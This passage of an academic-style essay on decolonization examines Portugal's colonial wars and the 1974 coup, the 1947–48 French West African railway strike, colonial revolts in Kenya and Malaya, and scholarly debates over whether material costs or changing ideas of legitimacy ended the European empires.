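Portugal was much poorer than the other three, and it had been under a dictatorship since 1926. António Salazar, who ruled from 1932 to 1968, renamed the colonies "overseas provinces" in 1951 and told the United Nations that Portugal had no colonies. Revolts began in Angola in 1961, Portuguese Guinea in 1963 and Mozambique in 1964. *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* argues that states founded on popular sovereignty, such as Britain and France, undermine their own empires, because their principles support colonial demands for autonomy and their colonial legislatures provide a place to make those demands. Portugal's long hold on its colonies is consistent with this argument, since Salazar's state did not recognize popular sovereignty at home.

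By 1974 the wars in Africa were taking a large share of Portugal's men and money. Maxwell, in *The Transition in Portugal*, estimates that one in four men of military age was in the armed forces. Military spending took at least 7 per cent of national income, a larger share than in the United States. The army had at least 170,000 men, of whom 135,000 were in Africa, though Maxwell elsewhere gives 160,000 men under arms there, perhaps because that figure includes the other services. Many of them were Africans recruited locally. About 900,000 people, mostly aged 18 to 35, left Portugal between 1960 and 1971, and employers complained of labour shortages.

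These burdens did not make the government change its policy. Portugal's economy grew quickly in the 1960s, so it could pay for the wars for longer than its poverty might suggest. But businesses had less and less reason to support them. In 1973, 48 per cent of exports went to the European Economic Community and 15 per cent to the colonies. Maxwell reports that industrialists disliked the wars, partly because the fighting damaged Portugal's chances of joining the Community, but that they said little in public.

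Portugal was isolated at the United Nations, but it faced less outside pressure than this isolation suggests. The United States wanted to keep using its air base in the Azores, Portuguese islands in the Atlantic. According to Maxwell, this repeatedly stopped Washington and its allies from pressing for change in Africa. The four colonial powers therefore faced similar criticism but unequal penalties for ignoring it.

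Spruyt's argument about vetoes can apply to the Portuguese dictatorship, even though a dictator should face few vetoes. They hardly mattered under Salazar, because he did not want to leave the colonies. His successor, Marcello Caetano, had suggested a federation in the early 1960s. When Caetano took over in 1968, the president, Admiral Américo Tomás, told him that keeping the colonies was a condition of his appointment, or "the armed forces will intervene". The army could block a withdrawal until some of its own officers removed the government.

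### Why the officers rebelled

The Portuguese officers' movement began as a dispute over promotion. The wars had left the army short of professional officers, and by 1969 applications to the military academy were 80 per cent lower than in 1961. In 1973 the government let conscripted officers become regulars after a short course and count all their earlier service towards seniority, which put some of them ahead of regulars who had waited years for promotion. Pay was another grievance. One captain complained that he had earned less commanding a company in Mozambique than a barber did in the town of Nampula. Some regulars were facing their fifth two-year tour in Africa.

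The plot continued after the government withdrew the decree and raised salaries in December 1973, so promotion and pay were not its only causes. Fewer than 200 of about 1,600 middle-ranking officers belonged to the movement, and some of them had political aims from the start. Major Melo Antunes, a longstanding opponent of the regime, at first dismissed the protest as "a reactionary cooperative in defense of privilege" and later helped to write the movement's programme. Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, who planned the coup, had absorbed theories of guerrilla struggle while working on psychological warfare in Guinea. Many others shared no ideology but had stopped believing that the wars had a purpose. In February 1974 General António de Spínola, who had commanded in Guinea, published a book criticizing the government's Africa policy.

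The officers' motives were both material and ideational. Their grievances brought together men who would probably not have joined a political conspiracy, and their political aims kept them together after the government had made concessions. War-weariness, like the "failure of will" in Hyam's scheme, belongs to both categories. The officers could have had these motives without accepting the norm in the General Assembly's declaration, and some of their ideas came from the guerrillas they were fighting.

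The coup of 25 April 1974 took less than a day, and Maxwell notes that only a handful of secret policemen defended Caetano. Crowds filled the streets afterwards and made the coup hard to reverse, but no mass movement had caused it. Spínola became president and still hoped for a federation, but soldiers in Africa had little wish to keep fighting for one. By July he had accepted the colonies' right to independence.

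Portugal shows that an international norm could fail for more than thirteen years to change the policy of a government that did not share it, faced no free elections and controlled what its people could read. The norm may still have had an indirect effect. African states that rejected colonial rule gave the guerrillas bases, and communist states, which also had strategic motives, gave them weapons. This support helped prolong the wars that wore the officers down. If so, the norm depended on the guerrillas to make staying materially harder for Portugal.

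### Four cases that were not separate

A comparison of four countries cannot isolate the effect of metropolitan politics very well. Portugal differed from Britain in wealth as well as regime, and Algeria differed from the Congo in settler population, legal status and distance from the metropole. Because there are more possible causes than countries, several theories will fit the evidence. Contrasts within the French case, between Algeria and Morocco or between the Fourth and Fifth Republics, are better evidence because more of the other conditions stay the same, though not all.

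The cases also influenced one another. In August 1958, speaking in Brazzaville, across the river from Léopoldville, de Gaulle offered the French African colonies a choice that included independence. Congolese politicians soon asked Belgium for the same. The war in Algeria frightened the Belgians and gave Macleod one of his arguments. Belgium's departure then gave Angolan rebels a base across the border, from which some attacked in March 1961. The war in Angola was therefore partly a result of Congolese independence.

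Smith and Jeppesen (2017), in *Britain, France and the Decolonization of Africa*, make such entanglements a main theme and argue for looking across imperial borders. Even dates of independence can be hard to compare. Their map dates Zimbabwe's independence to 1965, when the white minority broke with Britain, rather than 1980, when the majority came to power. The 1965 date puts Britain's departure from Rhodesia before its departure from Botswana, while the 1980 date puts it after Portugal had lost its entire African empire.

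Comparing metropoles also leaves out the people who were demanding independence. Kahler acknowledges that colonial nationalism supplied most of the pressure for change and that he does not try to explain it. Domestic politics can help explain why the French and Belgian governments responded differently to a riot, but not why people in Léopoldville rioted in January 1959.

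## Strikes, protest and revolt in the colonies

People in the colonies went on strike, rioted and rebelled over wages, land, prices and daily humiliation, as well as for an independent state. Whatever their reasons, strikes held up exports and revolts tied down troops, so governments in Europe could feel the effects. Explaining why people acted is therefore different from explaining how their actions changed decisions in London and Paris.

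### The railway strike of 1947–48

On 10 October 1947 about 17,000 African railwaymen and 2,000 dock workers in French West Africa stopped work, and most of them stayed out for more than five months. In *'Our Strike'*, Cooper (1996) reconstructed the strike from interviews with veterans and the reports of police spies, who attended the strikers' meetings and kept predicting that the men were about to give up.

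In 1946 the railway employed 478 Europeans and 1,729 Africans in its permanent grades, and 15,726 auxiliaries. The auxiliaries had no right to housing or allowances, and the railway could dismiss them for minor offences, although most worked there for years. An allowance for local living costs could raise basic pay by up to 70 per cent, and it heavily favoured the top ranks, which were mostly European. The union wanted a single scale of pay and benefits for all races, and permanent status for the auxiliaries.

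Ibrahima Sarr, a clerk who took over the union in May 1946, made this case in France's own terms. France had just abolished forced labour and was making all its colonial subjects citizens. Sarr condemned "antiquated colonial methods" in the name of a new France whose children would be "equal in duties and rights", and reminded his members that Africans had fought for France. In September 1947, the crowd waiting to hear him at Thiès, the main railway junction, waved three large French flags.

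Officials found it hard to reject this argument openly. In April 1947 the union struck for three days during a visit by the French president, and the railway accepted the single scale in principle. In August its board rejected the agreement. The railway said that giving about 2,000 auxiliaries permanent status would more than triple its deficit, and that without a subsidy it would have to raise its rates by 130 per cent. By October the two sides were arguing about starting dates, examinations, leave, housing and allowances. Cooper thinks the underlying issue was who would control how equality was put into practice.

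The strikers survived on help from farming relatives, merchants and a co-operative that had stocked up at harvest time. The chief labour inspector, Pierre Pelisson, concluded that these ties made African strikers harder to starve out than European ones. On 1 November only 38 Africans were at work. The railway hired replacements and brought about 300 railwaymen from France, but in mid-February the line from Dakar was still carrying only 43 per cent of its usual goods and 12 per cent of its usual passengers.

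Soldiers ended a strike at Thiès in 1938 by shooting six strikers dead. During the 1947 railway strike, officials discussed conscripting the strikers and threatened to evict them from railway housing, but did neither. A court sentenced Sarr to twenty days in prison for leading an illegal strike, but he never served them. Robert Delavignette, a senior official in Paris, warned that toughness would not solve the problem if France seemed to be going back on union rights and the abolition of forced labour. The railway probably also feared that skilled men would leave for good if it evicted them. France's promises limited the force it was willing to use, and waiting was expensive because the strikers could hold up exports.

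A new high commissioner settled the strike in March 1948. The union won a 20 per cent pay rise, a promise that nobody would be punished for striking, and somewhat better terms for the auxiliaries. The railway kept control of housing and built the old unequal allowances into the new pay scale. By 1950 more than 31 per cent of the staff had permanent status, up from about 12 per cent before the strike. According to a 1952 financial review, the cost of this change was a major reason for the railway's high charges and weak finances. By its estimate, auxiliaries' pay had risen by 77 per cent since 1948, although some of that presumably made up for inflation.

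### From equal pay to self-government

After the railway strike, the railwaymen went back to work for a French employer, and French rule continued. But Cooper (2013), in *Out of Empire*, argues that claims like theirs made the empire unsustainable. Once Africans were citizens of the same French Union, they could ask for whatever other citizens had. In 1952, after six years of debate and a general strike across West Africa, the French parliament passed a labour code that gave African wage earners a forty-hour week, paid holidays and collective bargaining. During the debates, Léopold Senghor, a Senegalese deputy, told parliament that Africans now had "a mystique of equality". Workers in private firms won family allowances in 1956. Africans made similar claims about schools and veterans' pensions.

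A French minister complained in 1956 that citizenship had come to mean "equality in standard of living". That year France passed a law that gave each African territory universal suffrage and an elected government with power over its own budget. African politicians gained jobs and money to distribute, but they had to meet wage claims from local taxes. A union in Dakar that wanted French rates of pay would have to persuade African ministers, whose voters would bear the cost. Cooper calls this a Faustian bargain. It protected French taxpayers but removed much of African leaders' reason to stay with France. Within five years all of French West Africa was independent.

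This account of the railwaymen's strike shows most clearly how an idea can become a material cost. France had endorsed the principle that citizens of one state should have equal pay and benefits whatever their race. It did so to make its rule more legitimate, so officials could not easily deny the principle. Railwaymen would have wanted more money anyway, but the principle gave them more reason to compare their pay with a Frenchman's and a stronger argument when they did. Had they not gone on strike, officials could have accepted the principle and put off paying for it indefinitely.

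A weakness of this account is that France had not paid very much by 1956. Development aid was still small beside the cost of the colonial wars, and the railway could pass much of its wage bill on to its customers in Africa. The argument therefore depends on what France would have had to pay if it had kept its promise of equality. Extending French social benefits to tens of millions of much poorer people would have been hugely expensive, and ministers knew this without an exact figure. They also wanted to avoid a second Algerian war. Cooper gives both motives, which are hard to separate because the 1956 law served both.

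Cooper points out that Portugal, which never tried to make its empire more participatory, did not face such claims and kept its colonies longer. The Congo fits this pattern less well, because Belgium left without ever offering the Congolese citizenship in a common state. Britain did not offer Africans seats in Parliament either, so they made their claims mostly to the government of each colony. In the Gold Coast, riots in 1948 allowed Kwame Nkrumah and other politicians to argue that only an African government could keep order. Nkrumah's party won the election of 1951 while he was in prison, and the British released him to lead the government. Fear of disorder seems to have mattered more there than the cost of equal wages.

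### Where France refused equality

Cooper, in *Citizenship between Empire and Nation*, describes French West African leaders as firmly anticolonial but not nationalist in the usual territorial sense. Senghor wanted an African federation that would join France as an equal partner. Lawrence, in *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism*, asks why movements elsewhere in the French empire had been demanding independence since the war.

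Lawrence starts with the variety of demands made in 1945. Ho Chi Minh had declared Vietnam independent, and a Moroccan party was organizing demonstrations for independence. But leaders in Martinique, Guadeloupe, French Guiana and Réunion wanted their territories to become French departments, with the same status as those in France. Algerian leaders were divided between independence and reform. Lawrence treats demands for equal rights as an alternative to nationalism, because reformers wanted to make the state democratic while nationalists wanted to replace it. Other historians have often treated these demands as an early stage of nationalism.

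Lawrence's first finding is that movements turned to independence where France refused equality. The four territories that wanted to become departments did so in 1946, and calls for independence there remained weak. Senegal allows a closer comparison because people in its four oldest French towns had been able to vote in French elections since 1848, while most other Senegalese could not. In *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18* (McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015), a discussion of her book, Lawrence says that Senegal lets her follow what happened when France granted rights to a population and then withdrew them. She finds that as long as people were making progress towards equality, they kept asking for more of it rather than for a state of their own.

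Refusal gave people a motive, but mass protest also needed an opportunity. Nationalist protest broke out in nine of the eleven French colonies that foreign forces occupied during the Second World War, and in none of the twenty-one that stayed under French control. The occupiers included the Allies, who landed in Morocco, Algeria and Madagascar in 1942. Lawrence also counted nationalist events in Morocco month by month from 1934 to 1956 and found them more likely when French authority was disrupted. In November 1942, the month the Allies landed in Morocco, French officials there reported that Moroccans' attachment to France was "deeper and more sincere than ever". The Moroccan independence party formed just over a year later.

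These results count against the view that nationalism simply spread from one colony to another as people heard about it. On that view, the people of Dakar should have been among the first to demand independence, because the city had newspapers, parties, elections and constant contact with Paris. Lawrence also finds no clear tendency for more urban colonies to become nationalist sooner. She accepts that activists exchanged ideas and that international support helped, but neither explains why protest began in some colonies years before others.

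The comparison of occupied and unoccupied colonies, nine against none, is less decisive than it looks. The eight colonies of French West Africa shared one governor-general, so they were hardly separate cases. Cameroon looks like an exception, since a party there demanded independence and revolted in 1955 although no foreign army had occupied the territory. MacDonald points out that most of the places that gained equality were small and had long been French, so they might never have wanted independence anyway. Lawrence replies that politics and ideology in France, not forecasts of who would rebel, determined who received equal rights. That answers the charge that France rewarded only loyal colonies, but what happened in Martinique still does not show what Algeria would have done with full equality.

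In the roundtable, Lawrence agrees that escalating demands for equal treatment made equality less attractive to French politicians and affected their decision to leave. She does not claim that nationalist movements were the main cause of decolonization, so her account is compatible with Cooper's. The demand for equality raised the prospective cost of the empire. When France handed power to separate territories in 1956 instead of paying, politics shifted to those territories and talk of independence grew.

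### Indian districts in the Depression

India fits Lawrence's second argument poorly, because it had a mass nationalist movement without a foreign occupation. She replies that the movement was already under way before the war and that a movement is easier to sustain than to start. Her reply does not explain how the movement grew so large in the first place.

In *Forging a Non-Violent Mass Movement*, Bhavnani and Jha (2018) compare Indian districts. They measured how much the value of each district's products changed between 1923, the last normal year for trade, and 1931, just after the worst of the Great Depression reached India. They compared this change with three signs of support for independence: votes and turnout in the provincial elections of 1937, protest in 1942 according to secret intelligence reports, and Congress membership in 1946. World prices did not depend on any one district's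 politics, so if trade losses and support for independence were linked, it is unlikely that local nationalism had caused the losses.

Districts where export values had fallen moderately were more likely to support the movement than those where values had risen or had fallen the most. This pattern is hard to explain if people simply rebelled when they became desperate. Literacy, the presence of journalists, and religious and ethnic uniformity mattered less than theories of nationalism suggest.

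Bhavnani and Jha explain the pattern by a bargain between groups that had different interests in trade. Indian industrialists, who financed Congress, wanted protection from imports. Farmers who grew export crops had more to gain from open trade, and they needed landlords and other middlemen to reach foreign buyers. When prices collapsed, many farmers turned from cash crops to food and depended less on open trade and middlemen. Britain made matters worse by keeping the rupee at a high fixed rate against the pound, which made Indian exports expensive. Congress could now offer farmers land reform, a promise that was believable only if Indians controlled the government. Tea, coffee and tobacco growers with privileged access to the British market still had a reason to prefer the empire. The worst-hit exporters may have had one too, if they stood to gain most from a recovery in trade. In an earlier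 article, *Gandhi's Gift* (2014), Bhavnani and Jha described the Depression as the shock that made such a deal possible.

The district data fit this explanation but do not show that farmers made this calculation. Export districts may also have differed in other ways, such as the strength of their landlords. The election results are limited too, because only about 30 million people could vote in 1937, and the poorest labourers were mostly not among them. Still, the timing is suggestive, since Gandhi's first national campaign, in 1920–22, drew little civil disobedience outside the towns, while the campaign of 1930 reached the countryside. Nationalists had called for self-rule before 1930, but by then many farmers had lost a reason to ignore the call.

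Bhavnani and Jha give nearly as much weight to how Congress worked as to grievances, since a campaign also needs organization. From 1920 Congress leaders had to give up government posts, and lawyers among them had to stop practising. A member could rise by going to prison for peaceful disobedience, which did not require wealth or high caste. The share of lawyers on the national committee fell from 65 per cent in 1919 to 21 per cent in 1923, although the occupations of many newer members are unknown. Bhavnani and Jha argue that these sacrifices selected people who would follow unpopular orders. After a crowd burned down a police station at Chauri Chaura in February 1922 and killed 22 policemen, Gandhi called off the whole campaign, and Congress members across India obeyed.

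The arrests of 9 August 1942, at the start of the Quit India movement, provide a test of the importance of organization. By one estimate, around 60,000 organizers were arrested. Protest turned from peaceful to violent almost at once, but less so in districts where Congress had had more local organizations in the 1930s. The before-and-after comparison is weak on its own, because the campaign was only a day old and the arrests made people angry. The difference between districts is better evidence, since people everywhere had heard that Gandhi was in prison.

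Organization also affected how much difficulty protest caused Britain. Violence gave the government a reason to use troops, as it did in 1942. Troops could less easily defeat a disciplined campaign by people who kept their jobs in the courts and tax offices but might stop obeying orders. Attlee described much the same danger to Bevin.

### Mau Mau and Malaya

In Kenya, white settlers held much of the best farmland. Many Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group, lived on settler farms as squatters, working for the owner in return for a plot and grazing rights. After 1945 settlers cut the squatters' plots and herds as they expanded their own production. The Mau Mau movement, whose fighters called themselves the Land and Freedom Army, bound its members by oath and began killing Africans who worked with the government, as well as some settlers. The governor declared an emergency in October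 1952.

Britain won the war against the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya. By the official count, its forces killed more than 11,000 of them. The colonial government hanged over a thousand people, detained at least 80,000 and moved about a million into guarded villages. The main fighting ended with the capture of the rebel leader Dedan Kimathi in October 1956, and Kenya became independent seven years later.

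The Malayan Communist Party, whose members were mostly ethnic Chinese, had fought the Japanese during the Second World War. It took up arms against the British in 1948, after two years of strikes on plantations and docks. The British moved about half a million rural people into fenced "New Villages" to cut the guerrillas off from food and recruits. By 1955 the guerrillas had retreated deep into the jungle, and in 1957 Malaya became independent under a government that opposed them.

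A revolt that failed militarily could still make the rulers leave if it raised the costs they expected in future. Suppose ministers think there is a one in ten chance of a revolt in the next decade, and that suppressing it would cost £55 million, roughly what the campaign in Kenya cost. The expected cost is £5.5 million. If they defeat a first revolt but conclude that the chance of another is one in two, the expected cost rises to £27.5 million. Victory can also lower the expected cost, if ministers conclude that another revolt is less likely because the rebels are dead, imprisoned or discouraged.

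British ministers do not seem to have concluded at first from the Mau Mau revolt that Kenya was too expensive to hold. More than two years after the main fighting ended, they were still planning to stay for many more years. Tanganyika and Uganda, which had no comparable revolt, became independent before Kenya did. If Mau Mau had directly forced Britain out, we would expect Kenya to have become independent first, although its settlers were an extra obstacle.

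The case for an indirect effect is stronger. Macleod feared bloodshed across British Africa, not only in Kenya. Mau Mau had shown ministers how much money and what methods it could take to defeat a single revolt, and they were making policy to avoid another. In 1962 the Colonial Secretary told the Cabinet that officials throughout Kenya thought the advance to independence was too rapid but could see no way to slow it. Cooper quotes the reason, which was that delay risked "provoking a violent African reaction". Smith and Jeppesen also say that unrest in the colonies contributed to the growing impression in the late 1950s that empire cost more than it was worth.

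The two victories also made it easier for Britain to leave. In Malaya, it could hand power to an elected government under Tunku Abdul Rahman that was friendly to British business and hostile to the communists. In Kenya, the government had rewarded Kikuyu loyalists during the emergency with land and official posts, which they stood to lose in a radical takeover. Even Jomo Kenyatta, whom the British had imprisoned as the leader of Mau Mau, came to look like the best hope of peace. If Britain had feared a hostile successor, it might have held on longer, as Washington wanted it to do in British Guiana.

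In Malaya the rebels also gave their opponents something to bargain with. When the Tunku met the communist leader Chin Peng at Baling in December 1955, Chin Peng said his men would stop fighting if the elected government gained control of defence and internal security. The Tunku refused his other terms, but went to London a few weeks later with a new argument for taking over those powers. The talks set August 1957 as the target for independence. Britain might well have agreed to it anyway, because the Tunku's alliance had just won 51 of 52 elected seats. MacDonald credits Britain's timely constitutional concessions with dampening nationalist demands in Malaya, though the insurgency helps explain why Britain wanted to make them.

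### Land, wages and local power

The independence that followed does not show that all these people were fighting for it. Mansour Niang, a veteran of the railway strike, denied in 1994, 47 years later, that the "spirit of independence" had been behind it. He said the strikers wanted respect for their professional worth. His memory could be at fault, but by then it would have been easier to claim a part in the national struggle than to deny one. Independence would also have weakened the strikers' case, since they were claiming equality with Frenchmen as members of the same state.

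The main political parties also kept their distance from the strike. According to two veterans, Senghor privately told the strike committee that he supported the strike, but he did not campaign for it. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, whose party in the Ivory Coast had grown out of an association of cocoa planters, apparently helped persuade railwaymen there to return to work in January 1948, at harvest time. Cooper says the strike "began and ended as a railway strike", although he thinks it gave people the confidence to confront the French over more than their pay.

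Other groups had different aims. Peasants and fishermen in French West Africa had little reason to compare themselves with workers in France, and Cooper thinks appeals to African unity against French humiliation meant more to them. Many Kikuyu fought over land and over who would have authority in their communities, and other Kikuyu fought against them. In Malaya, the largest Malay protest of the period opposed a 1946 British plan that reduced the sultans' powers and gave citizenship to many Chinese. Britain dropped the plan within two years. In the Gold Coast, a movement in Asante, once a powerful kingdom, used the language of nationhood against Nkrumah's party.

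This is a good objection to the claim that a shared belief in the nation-state brought down the empires, but a much weaker one to the claim that colonized people did. A strike over allowances stopped as many trains as a strike for independence would have, and the British needed troops in Kenya whether the rebels were fighting for a nation or for land. The strikers' and rebels' aims were also not purely material. The railwaymen judged their pay by a standard of equality, and the squatters believed that the land they had lost was rightfully theirs.

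The objection matters most in explaining why nation-states replaced the empires. The people who made colonial rule harder to maintain often had little control over what followed. Many Mau Mau veterans received no land after 1963, when Kenya's new government sold former settler farms to Africans who could pay. Nkrumah restricted the unions and farmers' groups that had helped him to power. Sarr entered politics with Senghor's party, and after independence Senghor's government imprisoned him, which the French had never done.

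## Changing arguments about the right to rule

Strikers and rebels in the colonies wanted different things, but the Asian and African governments that took up their cause at the United Nations asked for independence. The UN Charter of 1945 described the administration of colonies as a "sacred trust". In 1970 the General Assembly called the continuation of colonialism a crime. Some scholars think this change in what a government could publicly defend did more to end the empires than debt or war.

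Studies of changing arguments about the right to rule rely mostly on speeches, resolutions and campaign literature. These sources are good evidence of which arguments people used and when, but weaker evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone with the power to give up a colony.

### Resolution 1514

On 14 December 1960 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had asked for the debate, but the Assembly preferred a text from 43 Asian and African countries to the Soviet draft. The resolution declared that subjecting a people to foreign domination denied them fundamental human rights, and that all peoples had a right to self-determination. It called for immediate steps to transfer power in every territory not yet independent, and said that a lack of political, economic,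 social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Three years earlier, Norman Brook's officials in London had treated a lack of preparation as a good reason to delay.

No country voted against the declaration. Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and Spain abstained, along with the United States, Australia, South Africa and the Dominican Republic. The Netherlands, which still ruled the western half of New Guinea, voted for it. The declaration was not legally binding and set no penalty for ignoring it.

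The vote also came too late to explain the largest burst of independence. All seventeen African colonies that became independent in 1960 had done so by the end of November. If ideas were decisive, the opinions behind the vote must already have changed government policy by then.

### Independence without a test of readiness

The political scientist Robert Jackson argued in the early 1990s that the rules for becoming a state had changed. Reus-Smit (2001) summarizes and then criticizes this argument in *Human rights and the social construction of sovereignty*. In Jackson's account, until the late 1950s a territory had to show that it could govern itself and provide for its citizens before other states would recognize it. He calls this ability empirical sovereignty. European governments judged it by a "standard of civilization" that ranked peoples as civilized, barbarian or savage. Around 1960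 every colony acquired a claim to what he calls juridical sovereignty, a legal right to independence whatever its condition. Colonial powers could then no longer justify staying by saying that a colony was not ready.

Changing arguments about the right to rule help most in explaining the independence of colonies that could not have forced their rulers out. Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, was poor and landlocked and had no armed liberation movement, but it became independent in August 1960. Reus-Smit quotes the historian R. F. Holland, who accepted that Europe's power had declined but thought it "very doubtful" that it had declined in relation to Upper Volta.

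France may have left Upper Volta because it had little reason to stay while the colony's richer neighbours were leaving. Although a weak colony cost little to hold, France also lost little by giving it up. But this does not explain why Upper Volta then survived as a state. In 1890 a European power would probably have annexed a territory so weak, but after 1960 nobody tried. Jackson's new rule helps to explain why weak new states did not pass to another ruler, as Germany's colonies had after the First World War.

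Reus-Smit accepts that the rule changed and that the change sped up decolonization. He objects that Jackson describes the new rule without explaining why it replaced the old one.

### How ideas could end an empire

Philpott (2001) argues in *Revolutions in Sovereignty* that new ideas about justice change the political order when enough people adopt them, demand a different order, and lobby, protest and rebel until they get it. He applies this account to the Protestant Reformation, which he thinks produced Europe's system of sovereign states by 1648, and to the end of the colonial empires, where the ideas were nationalism and racial equality. In his theory, ideas first change people's identities, so that the subjects of a distant king come to think of themselves as a nation. The ideas then give believers what he calls social power over the elites who can change the rules, even if those elites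 don't share their beliefs.

The notion of social power makes the theory more plausible, because ministers could have acted on an idea without accepting it. But it also makes ideas hard to separate from material causes. A boycott costs the ruler money, and in Philpott's theory it is also how an idea takes effect. He accepts that material forces contributed to the end of empire, but disputes that the growing loss of money and lives was enough to cause it.

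Philpott tests the theory by asking whether empires broke up when the ideas arrived, and most readily where they were strongest. If ideas caused the change, shifts in class, technology or the balance of power should match the events less well. The colonial evidence is mixed. Indians were demanding self-rule decades before independence in 1947. In the French empire, Lawrence found that close contact with French politics did not lead to early nationalism in a colony, while wartime occupation often did. Perhaps ideas produce mass protest only once the ruler is weakened, in which case the weakness is also a cause.

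Crawford (2002), in *Argument and Change in World Politics*, makes the bolder claim that ethical arguments, rather than power politics or economics, explain decolonization. She breaks an argument about what to do into a goal, a belief about cause and effect, and a conclusion. An official might argue that Europeans ought to help less advanced peoples, that colonial rule helps them, and that Europeans should therefore rule. One critic could challenge the belief about cause and effect with reports of massacres or forced labour. Another could challenge the goal by denying that some peoples are more advanced than others. A third could accept the whole argument and ask when the help will be finished.

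These exchanges affect what later speakers can take for granted. An official who has justified colonial rule by its benefits to Africans cannot easily defend forced labour by citing the price of rubber.

In a 2005 review of *Argument and Change in World Politics*, Alena Drieschová summarises the book's history of these arguments. British campaigners against the slave trade persuaded the public to see slaves as human beings like themselves, though they did not intend to end the empire. By the late nineteenth century, Europeans were condemning conduct in Africa that they had thought legitimate in the conquest of Latin America. After the First World War, the League of Nations set up a commission to supervise the powers that now governed former German and Ottoman territories. It expected them to develop the territories rather than exploit them, and this expectation gradually spread to ordinary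 colonies. On this account, colonial rule at first needed no defence, later had to be defended by its results, and by 1960 could not be defended even by good results.

This history gives European reformers much of the credit. The New Rambler Review's *The Long Dialogue between Worldmaking and Empire* gives a larger role to anticolonial leaders such as Nkrumah, who adopted the principle of self-determination and gave it a new basis, an attack on slavery and racial hierarchy. *Decolonisation and The Erosion of the Imperial Idea*, a handbook chapter, also warns against treating decolonization mainly as the spread of European ideas.

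### Self-determination as a human right

Reus-Smit's own explanation starts with a problem facing the first countries to become independent after 1945. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, self-determination had meant a right of ethnic nations in Europe. But Nazism had since made ethnic claims suspect, and most colonies contained several ethnic groups, so campaigners against empire needed a different basis for the right.

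In 1950 Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the Human Rights Commission to study self-determination. The commission was then drafting the human rights treaties that became the two International Covenants of 1966. When it failed to begin the study, a group of states that included India, Egypt and Indonesia called for an article on self-determination in the treaties themselves. They argued that no other human right was safe without it. In December 1952 the Assembly agreed that self-determination was "a prerequisite to the full enjoyment of all fundamental human rights". The right became the first article of both covenants. Basu Mellish, in *UN Resolution 1514*, traces the same argument through the 1955 conference of Asian and African governments at Bandung, in Indonesia, to the declaration of 1960.

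Political scientists call this technique grafting. Campaigners attach a new claim to a value their audience already accepts, as opponents of land mines later did with the rule that armies should spare civilians. In the late 1940s Western governments were presenting human rights as the answer to Nazism, which made it awkward for them to argue that those rights did not apply in their colonies. In *Protean Power and Revolutions in Rights*, Reus-Smit recounts that Australia, Canada and the United States nevertheless joined the colonial powers in trying to limit how far the human rights treaties applied to colonies, but the newly independent states defeated them.

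The historian Samuel Moyn denies that decolonization had anything to do with human rights. He takes the description of self-determination as a "prerequisite" for other rights to mean that it ranked above the rights of individuals. Reus-Smit thinks the word meant only that people under foreign rule could not secure their other rights. Evidence from the early 1950s supports Reus-Smit's reading. India and Lebanon insisted on the importance of civil and political rights, and India wanted individuals to be able to complain to the UN about their own governments. Many of the same states later resented such scrutiny, which fits Moyn's reading better. If Moyn is right, an idea may still have helped to end the empires, but that idea was the independence of peoples rather than individual rights.

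### Reus-Smit's argument step by step

Reus-Smit's case that legitimacy mattered more than material power runs roughly as follows:

1. The Second World War weakened the European powers, but more visibly in some colonies than in others, and most of them responded by renewing their commitment to empire.
2. The United States and the Soviet Union had both opposed colonialism, but Washington sided with the colonial powers as the Cold War intensified. Moscow's position clashed with its own rule over other peoples and with the views of leading post-colonial states.
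3. Anticolonial movements were strong in some colonies and weak in others.
4. Even so, several empires collapsed at nearly the same time. Within about two decades, empire itself went from a normal form of rule to a disgrace.
5. Causes that varied so much from colony to colony cannot explain such a general collapse.
6. The loss of legitimacy affected every empire, so it must be a large part of the explanation.

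There is plenty of evidence that the material causes were uneven. American policy, for example, worked against the Dutch in Indonesia but for the French in Indochina. The collapse was less general than Reus-Smit suggests, since Portugal ignored the declaration of 1960 for more than thirteen years.

Reus-Smit's conclusion does not follow from these premises, because different causes could each have been enough to end empire in different colonies. These causes were related through the Second World War, so it is no strange coincidence that they all took effect within twenty years. The war put armed nationalists in control of much of Java, left Britain unable to depend on Indian officials and soldiers, and left France trying to win back African loyalty with promises of citizenship. A single shock that affected each colony differently would produce the unevenness that Reus-Smit describes.

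The war explains independence in Asia in the 1940s better than in Africa in 1960, but imitation could account for the delay. Suppose each of ten colonies costs its ruler £10 million a year to hold. The least valuable is worth £9.5 million a year, the next £10.5 million, and so on up to £18.5 million. At first the ruler loses money only on the least valuable colony, and leaves it. Suppose also that each departure encourages protest elsewhere and adds £1 million to the annual cost of every remaining colony. The second colony now costs £11 million and is worth £10.5 million, so the ruler leaves it too. The same happens with each of the others until all ten are independent, although nobody's opinion of colonial rule has changed.

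De Gaulle's offer at Brazzaville led to demands in the Congo, and the war in Algeria worried ministers in Brussels and London. But people in one colony will copy those in another only if they think they could have what their neighbours won. That belief may be a judgement about what rulers will tolerate, a conviction about equality, or both.

Shared shocks and imitation explain less well why empire lost its standing as an institution, since earlier empires had collapsed without discrediting empire itself. The UN General Assembly linked self-determination to human rights in 1952, when almost all of Africa was still under colonial rule. This timing weakens the argument that decolonization changed opinion because each new state added an anticolonial vote at the United Nations.

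Reus-Smit says that empire's loss of standing in the world destroyed what legitimacy it still had locally, and that rulers who answered with force only made more enemies, but he does not show how a United Nations resolution weakened a government's control of a colony. As he points out, the rate of independence tripled after 1960, but the resolutions of 1952 had no comparable effect. French policy in West Africa changed in 1956 and British policy in East Africa after 1959, for reasons that included wage claims, the war in Algeria and the killing of detainees at Hola in Kenya.

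### Crawford's tests

In the chapter *Alternative explanations, counterfactuals, and causation*, Crawford acknowledges that economic and balance-of-power explanations of decolonization are powerful. Her replies, as Drieschová reports them, depend largely on what rulers could have done if ethical beliefs had not restrained them.

Crawford responds to the claim that colonies had become unprofitable by arguing that this happened because reformers had persuaded governments. Rulers now had to build schools and hospitals that earlier governments would not have considered. This explanation, which resembles Cooper's account of wages in French West Africa, is partly right. But it covers only the smaller part of French spending, since most of the money went on the colonial wars. Crawford's argument would be more convincing if spending had risen where reformers were influential and stayed low where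 they were not.

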